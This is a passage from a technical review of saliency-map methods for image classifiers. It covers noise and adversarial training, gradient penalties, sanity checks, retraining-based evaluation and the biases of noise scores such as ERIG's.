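Averaging, filters and masks leave the trained classifier unchanged. Researchers can also train a classifier to have a clean raw gradient map. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, gave a reason to prefer this. Attackers build adversarial examples from the raw gradient, so smoothing the background of a map may hide real sensitivity there. They suspected that maps need smoothing because of a fault in the network, not in the map.

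### Noise in training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss $\ell$, usually $-\log P_c$ for the correct class $c$. The simplest way to get smoother gradients is to add fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to every training image $x$, so that the loss becomes $\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\varepsilon)]$.

A linear classifier shows why this helps. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, and the classifier $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to output their sum $y$. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, so training could end with the map $(1, 1)$ or with $(5, -3)$. With noise, the average squared error is

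$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The last term is $34\sigma^2$ for $(5,-3)$ and only $2\sigma^2$ for $(1,1)$, so noise favours the smooth map.

Smilkov and colleagues tested training with noise on MNIST and Inception v3 in 2017. Judging by eye, they found that it made the saliency maps cleaner, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps.

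*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) studied the same combination for another purpose. Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial examples by averaging a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image, which guarantees that no change below a certain Euclidean size can alter the prediction. Kaur et al. took a ResNet50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and repeatedly changed an image to raise the score of a chosen class. Each step followed the average gradient over 20 noisy copies, which is a signed SmoothGrad map.

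Such steps only make the picture grainy with an ordinary network, but with the smoothed network they produced recognisable features of the chosen class. At $\sigma = 0.25$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, these features were scattered over the picture, while at $\sigma = 1$ they tended to form a single object. The changes were large, averaging about a tenth of the pixel range, so the experiment shows where many gradient steps lead, not how clean a single map is. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a partial explanation through a theorem connecting training on Gaussian noise with aligning the classifier's gradients to those of the data distribution.

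### Gradient penalties and adversarial training

One can also penalise the gradient directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez minimised

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this in 1992 as double backpropagation, because training has to differentiate a gradient. On small pictures of digits, adversarial changes to the penalised networks often made a digit look like the one the attacker wanted, while changes to other networks looked like noise.

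However, the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while a saliency map shows the gradient of a class score. Adding the same rapidly varying function of the input to every class score would change all the maps but leave the probabilities, the loss and the penalty unchanged. So only experiments can show whether the penalty makes the maps cleaner.

Adversarial training uses the worst nearby image instead of a random one. If each pixel may change by at most $b$, the loss is

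$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le b}\; \ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + b \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The approximation holds for small $b$, because the worst change then moves every pixel by $b$ in whichever direction raises the loss. To first order, adversarial training therefore amounts to training with a gradient penalty that uses absolute values instead of squares.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested how close the two are on ImageNet with Swin transformers. The attack could change each pixel value by up to four grey levels. The last column correlates the brightness of the class-score map with the strength of the edges in the photograph, both on a logarithmic scale:

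| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.2% | 0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 |

The naturally trained network had its strongest gradients in flat parts of the picture, and both robust networks had theirs along edges. The penalty gave most of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation.

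The maps in the last row come from a network trained with a loss that rewards class-score gradients for matching the photograph's edges and does not penalize their size. Because the network was trained to produce this match, the match alone is little evidence of how the classifier works. But the network also resisted many attacks, so its behaviour changed along with its maps. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, had already found that training for gradients that match human perception makes networks more robust.

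Gradient penalties work much better with smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet50 with the same penalty and different activations. Its accuracy fell to 16.9% with ReLUs but reached 60.3% with the smooth GELU. Differentiating the penalty misses the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. Adversarial training worked about equally well with both activations. Smooth activations also reduce speckle by themselves, as the softened-ReLU experiment showed.

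Adversarial training can produce a clean map that is not smooth. In the two-pixel example, changing each pixel by up to $b$ can change the output by up to $b(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. This is $8b$ for the weights $(5,-3)$ and $2b$ for both $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. The loss therefore penalizes opposite signs at neighbouring pixels, but it does not favour spreading importance evenly over putting it all on one pixel.

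*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) builds on this to explain mathematically why the maps are sparse, since penalties on absolute values are known to push many values to zero. In its ResNet50 examples, the maps approach a sparse limit as $b$ shrinks, but natural training ($b = 0$) gives a noisy map.

### Why robust training removes the speckle

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the cleaner gradients by distinguishing two kinds of change to an image. Realistic images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A change along this surface turns one realistic image into another, while a change off the surface produces an unrealistic one, such as static.

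In the two-pixel example, the surface is the line $x_1 = x_2$. The gradient $(5,-3)$ is the sum of $(1,1)$, which lies along the line, and $(4,-4)$, which is perpendicular to it. All training images lie on the line, so nothing in ordinary training removes the second part. Training with noise or a penalty removes it completely without reducing accuracy.

Shrinking the first part makes the predictions less accurate. If the shared pixel value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, training with $\sigma = 0.15$ gives the weights $(0.97, 0.97)$, while training with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives $(0.73, 0.73)$, which underestimates every sum by 27%.

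To measure this in a network, Srinivas and colleagues add small random noise $u$ to an image, keep only its off-surface part $u_{\text{off}}$, and compare the effects:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]},$$

where $f$ is one of the classifier's outputs. They prove that for very weak noise this ratio equals the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length. It is 32/34, or 94%, for $(5,-3)$, and zero for $(1,1)$.

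They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial examples, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, using 128 dimensions compared with the images' 3,072. As the strength of training increased, the networks first became less sensitive to off-surface changes, while their sensitivity to on-surface changes stayed about the same. At still higher strengths, both sensitivities fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

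The gradients looked most like pictures at intermediate strengths of robustness training, so a more robust network does not always produce a better-looking map. Srinivas and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing each gradient with the direction in which an image generator would alter the photograph to make it more realistic. They used this direction as a substitute for the gradient of an ideal classifier, which nobody can compute.

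They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero on anything irrelevant to the class, such as grass that appears equally behind every animal. Their proof starts from

$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

At a grass pixel, every term $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ is the same, so the difference is zero. But this assumes more than their definition, which only requires the irrelevant pixels to have the same distribution in every class. For example, two pixels might be nearly equal in one class and nearly opposite in the other. Neither pixel alone helps identify the class, so one of them counts as irrelevant under the definition, but the best classifier needs both.

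Srinivas and colleagues tested a simpler case by placing the letter "A" above or below every MNIST digit and adding noise either to the letter or to the digit. An ordinary ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. Robust training thus discouraged sensitivity to useless pixels, which nothing did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the constant patch. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training must have this effect.

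*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that gradient steps also produce recognisable pictures with robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, used this link to test the robustness of 38 classifiers and vision-language models. They detected edges in a photograph and in the model's gradient, then measured how well the two sets of edges matched.

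With ten unlabelled photographs, this score ranked pairs of models in the same order as real attacks did in 83.7% of cases, against 50% for guessing. For five large models that answer questions about pictures, the figure was 73%. Scrambling the positions of the gradient's values substantially reduced the agreement, so robustness is related to where those values are as well as how large they are. Wang and colleagues describe a general theory of this connection as an open problem.

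### A total variation penalty in the loss

None of these losses refers to neighbouring pixels. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, added the smoothing prior to the loss itself:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \sim j} |\phi_i - \phi_j|,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and the sum is the map's total variation.

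For the attributions they used expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that takes its reference images $x'$ at random from the training set:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right],$$

with $\alpha$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. One random reference per image and training step was enough, because the errors average out over training. Integrated Gradients normally needs 20 to 300 gradients per map.

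On CIFAR-10, they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. Accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, but the network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images, although it had never trained on noise. The loss directly rewarded smoother maps, so the resistance to noise is better evidence that the classifier changed. When they limited the drop in accuracy to 1%, the network reached 92.5%, but the gain in robustness was small.

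They also fine-tuned a VGG16 on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data, and to 67.4% after another quarter of a pass with twice the penalty.

Smooth attributions do not always mean a smooth gradient, because the attribution formula multiplies the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have values of 0.9 and 0.1, and training-set averages of 0.5. A linear classifier with weights $(1,1)$ gives them attributions of 0.4 and −0.4, which differ by 0.8. Weights of $(1,-1)$ give attributions of 0.4 and 0.4, so there is no penalty. At a sharp edge, minimising the loss can therefore make the gradient rougher. Most neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, which may be why the fine-tuned VGG16's raw gradient maps also looked clearer.

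### A blur inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with a blur of the network's internal feature maps. They motivate it with a bound on how fast a gradient map can change, which they derive for a network with a single layer, $S(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient map is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Between two images $x$ and $x'$, $H'$ changes by at most its steepest slope times $|w \cdot (x'-x)|$, so

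$$\lVert \nabla S(x') - \nabla S(x)\rVert \;\le\; \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

For softplus, the largest $H''$ is $\beta/4$, so the bound gets looser as $\beta$ increases and the corner gets sharper. For a ReLU, the bound is infinite. Integrated Gradients has a similar bound with an extra term for the slope of $H$.

The proof assumes a single-layer network, in which every map is a multiple of the same weights $w$. If these are the striped weights $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the bound limits only how quickly the stripes brighten or fade, so it does not limit speckle. Bhusal and colleagues treat the result as motivation for deeper networks but do not extend the proof to them.

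Their filter block sits after the first convolutional or residual block. If $A$ is the stack of feature maps, the output is

$$A + C(G_s A),$$

where $G_s$ blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 filter and $C$ is a learned 1×1 convolution that mixes the blurred maps. Because the block adds the unblurred $A$ back in, it doesn't remove fine detail. If $C$ left the blurred maps unchanged, slow waves would double in height and the fastest would stay about the same. If $C$ multiplied them by −0.5, slow waves would halve, and the block would sharpen the feature maps. Training decides which of these happens.

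They compared natural training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the filter. Each cell gives the three results in that order:

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
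| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

The last two rows are for raw gradient maps. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal importance and close to 1 when a single pixel has all of it. On Imagenette, the share of misclassified photographs rose from 3.7% to 29.2% with adversarial training and to 33.4% with the filter, while the maps became hardly any sparser.

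Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and takes the worst case over small image changes that don't alter the prediction. Adversarially trained networks have higher values, from which Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps less stable in this sense. But adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which by itself raises the ratio. Suppose a network's map changes by 10% and its scores by 0.10, giving a ratio of 1. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 0.05, the ratio rises to 1.2 even though the map is more stable. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the filter increased their stability further.

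The filter's effect is uncertain. Adding it moved relative output stability part of the way back towards the natural network's value, by 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on Imagenette. The published formula gives the Gaussian a width of about 34 pixels for a 224-pixel image, so the nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter are almost equal and the filter is nearly identical to the plain mean filter that the paper tests separately. Yet the mean filter scored 2.52 on Imagenette and the Gaussian 2.77. If the code follows the formula, chance differences between training runs are probably larger than the improvement the paper credits to the filter. The paper also does not test the filter without adversarial training, which would have separated their effects.

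In their user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated raw gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ratings ran from 1 to 5:

| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the clearest map | 15% | 27% | 58% |

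The students clearly preferred the filtered maps when they saw all three side by side, but the filter added only 0.06 points of trust, and most of the gain came from adversarial training. Without knowing which network had made each map, they gave more trust to networks that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. The ratings therefore show that cleaner maps are more convincing, which is a risk as well as a benefit.

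### Which network the map explains

A clean map of a retrained network may not explain the original one, because the two can respond quite differently to the same images. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compared them on photographs repainted in other artistic styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet18 still recognised 7.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly before repainting, while an adversarially trained one recognised 18.8%.

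Lower accuracy on ordinary photographs does not explain this, because a third network, deliberately undertrained, recognised only 7.2%. The adversarially trained network relied more on shape and less on texture, and its SmoothGrad maps followed the outlines of objects. Those maps would mislead anyone using them to understand the ordinary network.

But the retrained network can be the one people use, and its raw gradient is then the exact derivative of the deployed classifier. Erion and colleagues similarly argue that smoothing a finished map, unlike their method, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

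This reply works for a developer who can still choose how to train a network and can accept lower accuracy. It does not help an auditor examining a system already in use, or an engineer who wants to know why an existing model misclassified an image. The filtered Imagenette network gets a third of its answers wrong, so few people would deploy it for the sake of its maps. The benefit may also be specific to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that adversarial training on some other kinds of data can make explanations less faithful.

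*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that training for stable maps does not guarantee that a model uses the right features. This limitation applies even when the retrained network is the one deployed. If gazelles nearly always stand on grass in the training photographs, a robust network can learn to recognise them by the grass, and its map will then cleanly highlight the grass.

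## Whether smoother maps explain the classifier better

Most people find a smooth map easier to read than a speckled one. Whether it also explains the classifier better depends on what the speckle is. Some researchers think the speckle reflects information the classifier uses, while others think it is a by-product of how networks compute derivatives.

### The case that speckle is evidence

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers can use patterns too faint for people to see. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a trained network placed it in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared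 with 10% for guessing. Only the faint alterations connected the training images to their new labels, so they must contain patterns that also help tell the classes apart in ordinary images.

Attackers build such alterations from the gradient, so the gradient must contain some of these patterns too. But a given dot in a map may not be part of a useful pattern. The new network learned from tens of thousands of altered images, so anything accidental in a single alteration would have averaged out.

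Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that a smoothed map is less faithful to the original network because it explains a surrogate. The classifier that seemed to find a solar panel through image noise fits this view. Adversarial training removes much of the speckle but also lowers accuracy. The lost accuracy may have come from fine patterns, but this evidence is indirect because adversarial training can also weaken a network's response to useful coarse patterns.

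### The case that speckle is an accident

Muzellec and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet50's gradient can be about as rough as a trained one's, even though the untrained network has not learned to use any evidence. Woerl and colleagues found that retraining a network also changes much of its map. This does not prove that the changing part is accidental, since each copy of a network could rely on different patterns.

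Muzellec and colleagues also argued that a filtered gradient predicts changes in the class score about as well as the full one. For ConvNeXt and ViT, they added a control that replaced the gradient with soft, randomly placed blobs. The blobs' prediction error was at least twice that of the most heavily filtered gradient, so the coarse part of a real gradient contains information beyond its smoothness. The control does not test whether the fine part is also informative.

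A dot in the raw map can be accidental and still be the correct derivative. For example, when two values nearly tie in a max-pooling layer, it is an accident which of them receives the gradient. The raw gradient is, by definition, correct for very small changes to the image. For larger changes, such as covering an ear or replacing the grass, neither the raw map nor the smoothed one is guaranteed to be accurate, so researchers have to test which is more accurate.

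### Randomising the network

A map that explains a trained classifier should change if the classifier loses its training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first, and comparing the map at each step with the original. Raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so they can't help anyone debug what a network has learned.

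SmoothGrad also passes, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that its map becomes a "noisy edge detector", not pure noise. Some of the outline in a SmoothGrad map may therefore come from the photograph and the network's architecture rather than from training.

For gradient × image and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. This happens because both methods multiply by the image. Suppose that 80% of the pixels are black, as in a typical MNIST digit, and that two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps are zero at every black pixel, so someone comparing them by eye would think that the networks had similar gradients.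 The rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98, while that of their signed values is about zero.

A second experiment trained networks on shuffled labels. They memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

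These tests can detect a method that ignores the network, but they don't settle the dispute about speckle, because the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both pass. Muzellec and colleagues found that FORGrad's filtering didn't change which methods passed.

### Why more change is not always better

Researchers have also ranked methods by how much their maps change, which gives speckled maps an advantage. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of fresh random numbers get nearly the best possible score on the usual measure, structural similarity, which compares two pictures patch by patch. Random maps share no pattern, so their similarity is always very low.

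Suppose a map is the sum of three parts: one with variance 1 that randomisation leaves unchanged, one with variance 1 that it changes completely, and speckle with variance 2 that it also changes completely. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is 1/4. If a filter removes only the speckle, the correlation rises to 1/2. The filtered map then seems less sensitive to the network, even though the filter did not change the other two parts.

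A good map should not change completely when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot either. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG16 and found that areas such as a lake surface and grass remained unimportant in the maps. In ResNet34, skip connections carry information past a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomising single layers were still clearly correlated. Guided Backpropagation does badly under randomisation, but Binder and colleagues found that it did much better than the raw gradient, gradient × image and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches.

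*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising a network's weights also makes its function less smooth, which would add noise to the gradients. A saliency map could then change because its speckle increased, whether or not the original speckle meant anything.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests have a different weakness. A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier may fail because of the holes rather than the loss of evidence. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new ResNet50 from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels were not essential.

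Retraining makes a large difference. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.5%. Hooker and colleagues also checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and the test began to remove the informative ones.

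They applied the method to photographs of food and birds, among others. Each network in the table received only 10% of the pixels. The "removed" columns show accuracy after removing the top-ranked 90% (lower is better), and the "kept" columns show accuracy after keeping only the top-ranked 10% (higher is better). On unmodified images, the networks reached 84.5% for food and 66.7% for birds.

| Ranking | Food, top 90% removed | Food, top 10% kept | Birds, top 90% removed | Birds, top 10% kept |
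|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge detector | 69.6 | 69.1 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Raw gradient | 78.4 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 73.1 | 12.4 | 55.3 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 74.2 | 9.2 | 55.0 |

In the removal test, plain SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Hooker and colleagues concluded that plain SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient and is no more accurate.

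The sign of the derivatives explains at least part of this gap. Hooker and colleagues ranked the unsquared maps by their signed values, so removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative derivatives. Those pixels can matter as much as the most positive ones. For SmoothGrad, the network was about equally accurate with either end of the ranking, at 83.1% and 83.3% on food. A signed ranking therefore seems to put important pixels at both ends.

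Hooker and colleagues suspected that a gradient's magnitude might matter more than its sign. They found that squaring a single gradient made it slightly better than random, far too little to explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared. But their results don't include a ranking by the absolute value of the averaged SmoothGrad map, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of discarding the sign from the effect of squaring before averaging.

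Plain SmoothGrad also beat the squared version by about ten points when the networks kept the top-ranked pixels. Hooker and colleagues give this keep test less weight because most methods score close together on it. They also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove more scattered pixels. A network can often fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, which is harder when a whole object, such as a bird, is missing. In the keep test, the same ability would help a method that selects scattered pixels.

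### How blur improves the score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of shape without using any explanation at all. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, then retrained the network:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
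| Accuracy, one random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

Neither choice depends on the classifier, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation. In the 2026 version of the paper, Song and colleagues also blurred real attribution maps with a width of $s = 1$. This improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant other researchers designed to stop the outline of the removed area from giving away the class. Without blurring, a map's total variation alone predicted most of the differences in accuracy between methods, with $R^2$ from 0.82 to 0.95.

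A blur that uses only the map can't add information about the classifier. Song and colleagues prove this with the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. They also construct a case where a map loses all its information but its score improves. Suppose the label always equals the first of two random pixels, and the map is $(2, 1)$ for one classifier and $(1, 2)$ for another. Replacing both maps with $(3, 2.9)$ removes all information about which classifier produced them. But the test, which removes the pixel with the highest value, now always removes the one that determines the label, so the average score improves.

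A blur can make information easier for a person to use even though it adds none, so the theorem doesn't show that blurred maps are worse. But it does mean a better score after blurring is not evidence that the map contains more information about the classifier. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own fine-grained maps, and smoothing the fine-grained maps closed the gap.

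Other tests have the opposite bias. The first three rows below come from Muzellec and colleagues' random maps, and the last row is Song and colleagues' comparison of pixels and rectangles:

| Test | Random scatter | Random patch | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, no retraining (lower is better) | 0.138 | 0.205 | Scatter |
| Insertion, no retraining (higher is better) | 0.179 | 0.187 | Patch, slightly |
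| μFidelity (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.14 | Scatter |
| Accuracy after removing 90% and retraining (lower is better) | 62% | 5% | Patch |

When pixels are removed, speckled maps do better with an ordinary classifier, which copes badly with scattered holes because it has never seen them. Smoother maps do better after retraining, because the classifier learns to ignore those holes. The raw gradient's deletion score was 0.127, only 0.011 better than a random scatter of pixels, so the deletion test barely measured the information in the gradient. The insertion test separated the two much more clearly, with a score of 0.316 for the raw gradient.

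Muzellec and colleagues mention a related advantage for methods that cover parts of an image. These methods measure nearly the same thing as the deletion test, so their design helps them score well on it.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task where they know what the classifier must use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) did this with pictures that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the correct map for the same picture was different for each. Raw gradient maps highlighted the right object for each network. So did Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 weight test, and its maps also differed visibly from a random network's. The paper concludes that randomisation test results depend on the task.

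SmoothGrad has mixed results in tests with planted answers. It was better than the raw gradient at finding the digits that Bykov and colleagues pasted on photographs, but neither map did better than chance at finding the background texture that Hoyer and colleagues tied to a digit.

In all these experiments, the planted evidence is an object or a large textured area, which a smooth map can mark without getting any fine detail right. None uses evidence at the scale of single pixels, like the stripes of the four-pixel classifier. A useful benchmark would include real networks trained on both kinds of evidence and test whether a saliency method finds each.

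### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

Myana and colleagues proposed a method in 2026 that makes maps smoother without blurring them or adding noise to the image. Like Integrated Gradients, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG) moves from a black image to the photograph in small steps. At each step $k$, the network's output changes by $\Delta f_k$, and the method divides this change among the pixels. Pixel $i$ receives the share

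$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is its derivative at that step and $\tau$ is a temperature, usually 3. The formula gives the most even shares possible for a chosen level of average squared gradient, which is where "entropy" comes in.

If three pixels have derivatives 3, 1 and 0, ERIG with $\tau = 3$ gives them shares of 89%, 6% and 4%. If the derivatives are ten times smaller, the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%. IDGI, which uses the squared gradients directly, gives 90%, 10% and 0% in both cases. ERIG therefore gives pixels nearly equal shares when all their gradients are weak, but preserves the differences between strong gradients.

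Myana and colleagues tested it on six networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet101, EfficientNet, MobileNetV4, ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3) and on five more with photographs of pets. These are some results for ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Noise score (higher is cleaner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 6.6 |
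| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 | 10.1 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 16.8 |

SmoothGrad's insertion score was less than half that of Integrated Gradients, yet its maps overlapped more with the object and had less noise. On all six ImageNet networks, SmoothGrad was likewise worse on both insertion and deletion but better on overlap. These results are strong evidence against choosing a method by how clean its maps look. The size of the deficit may depend on the test, since the two methods scored almost the same in Muzellec and colleagues' 2024 experiments on ResNet50.

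The overlap test is also biased, because it gives low scores to maps that highlight only a small part of the object. It scales each map to run from 0 to 1, marks the pixels above a threshold, and divides the area they share with the object by the total area covered by either. If an object covers 10,000 pixels and a map has 200 marked pixels, all inside the object, the overlap is only 0.02. This may be why IDGI has the worst overlap despite having the best insertion score.

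ERIG combined good insertion scores with the best overlap on all six networks, a better result than low noise alone. It led the strongest competing method by an average of only 0.44% on insertion, deletion and a related test, so the methods were practically tied on faithfulness. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts, its correctness score came within 1.5% of the strongest competing method's.

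### What a noise score measures

Myana and colleagues adapted two noise measures from photography. LINV-P cuts the map into small patches, looks for patterns that many patches share, and treats what remains as noise. LINV-C, the score in the table, passes this filter over the map:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The estimated noise variance is the mean of the squared results divided by 36. The score is minus the base-10 logarithm of that estimate, so each additional point means the estimated variance is ten times smaller.

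The filter responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, whatever caused them. The table shows how much each pattern adds to the estimated noise, per pixel of the pattern, when the values have size 1:

| Pattern in the map | Contribution to noise |
|---|---|
| Random speckle | 1 |
| Vertical line, one pixel wide | 0 |
| Diagonal line, one pixel wide | 1.9 |
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | 7.1 |

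If a classifier relies on a dog's leash, a correct map of the leash scores as almost noiseless when the leash hangs straight down, but as nearly twice as noisy as random speckle when it runs diagonally. A linear classifier with checkerboard weights would have a perfectly accurate map that scores as seven times as noisy as random dots. As with total variation, an evenly grey map would get the best possible score.

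The score also depends on the map's overall scale. Dividing every value by 1,000 adds 6 points without changing how the map looks, and the published formula includes no rescaling. The values in an ERIG map sum to one over the whole image, so when they are nearly even, they are all tiny. Some of ERIG's lead of 6.7 to 10.5 points over the next-best method could therefore come from scale.

The stability results suggest the same. On ResNet101, ERIG's maps changed about 116 times less than those of the best competing method in absolute terms, but only about 12 times less relative to the map's magnitude. Even the relative figure may overstate ERIG's stability, because an even grey background adds to a map's magnitude but never changes.

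The noise score kept rising as Myana and colleagues increased $\tau$, while faithfulness and overlap peaked near $\tau = 3$ and then declined. They advise using the noise measures only alongside tests of faithfulness and location.

### Whether maps help people

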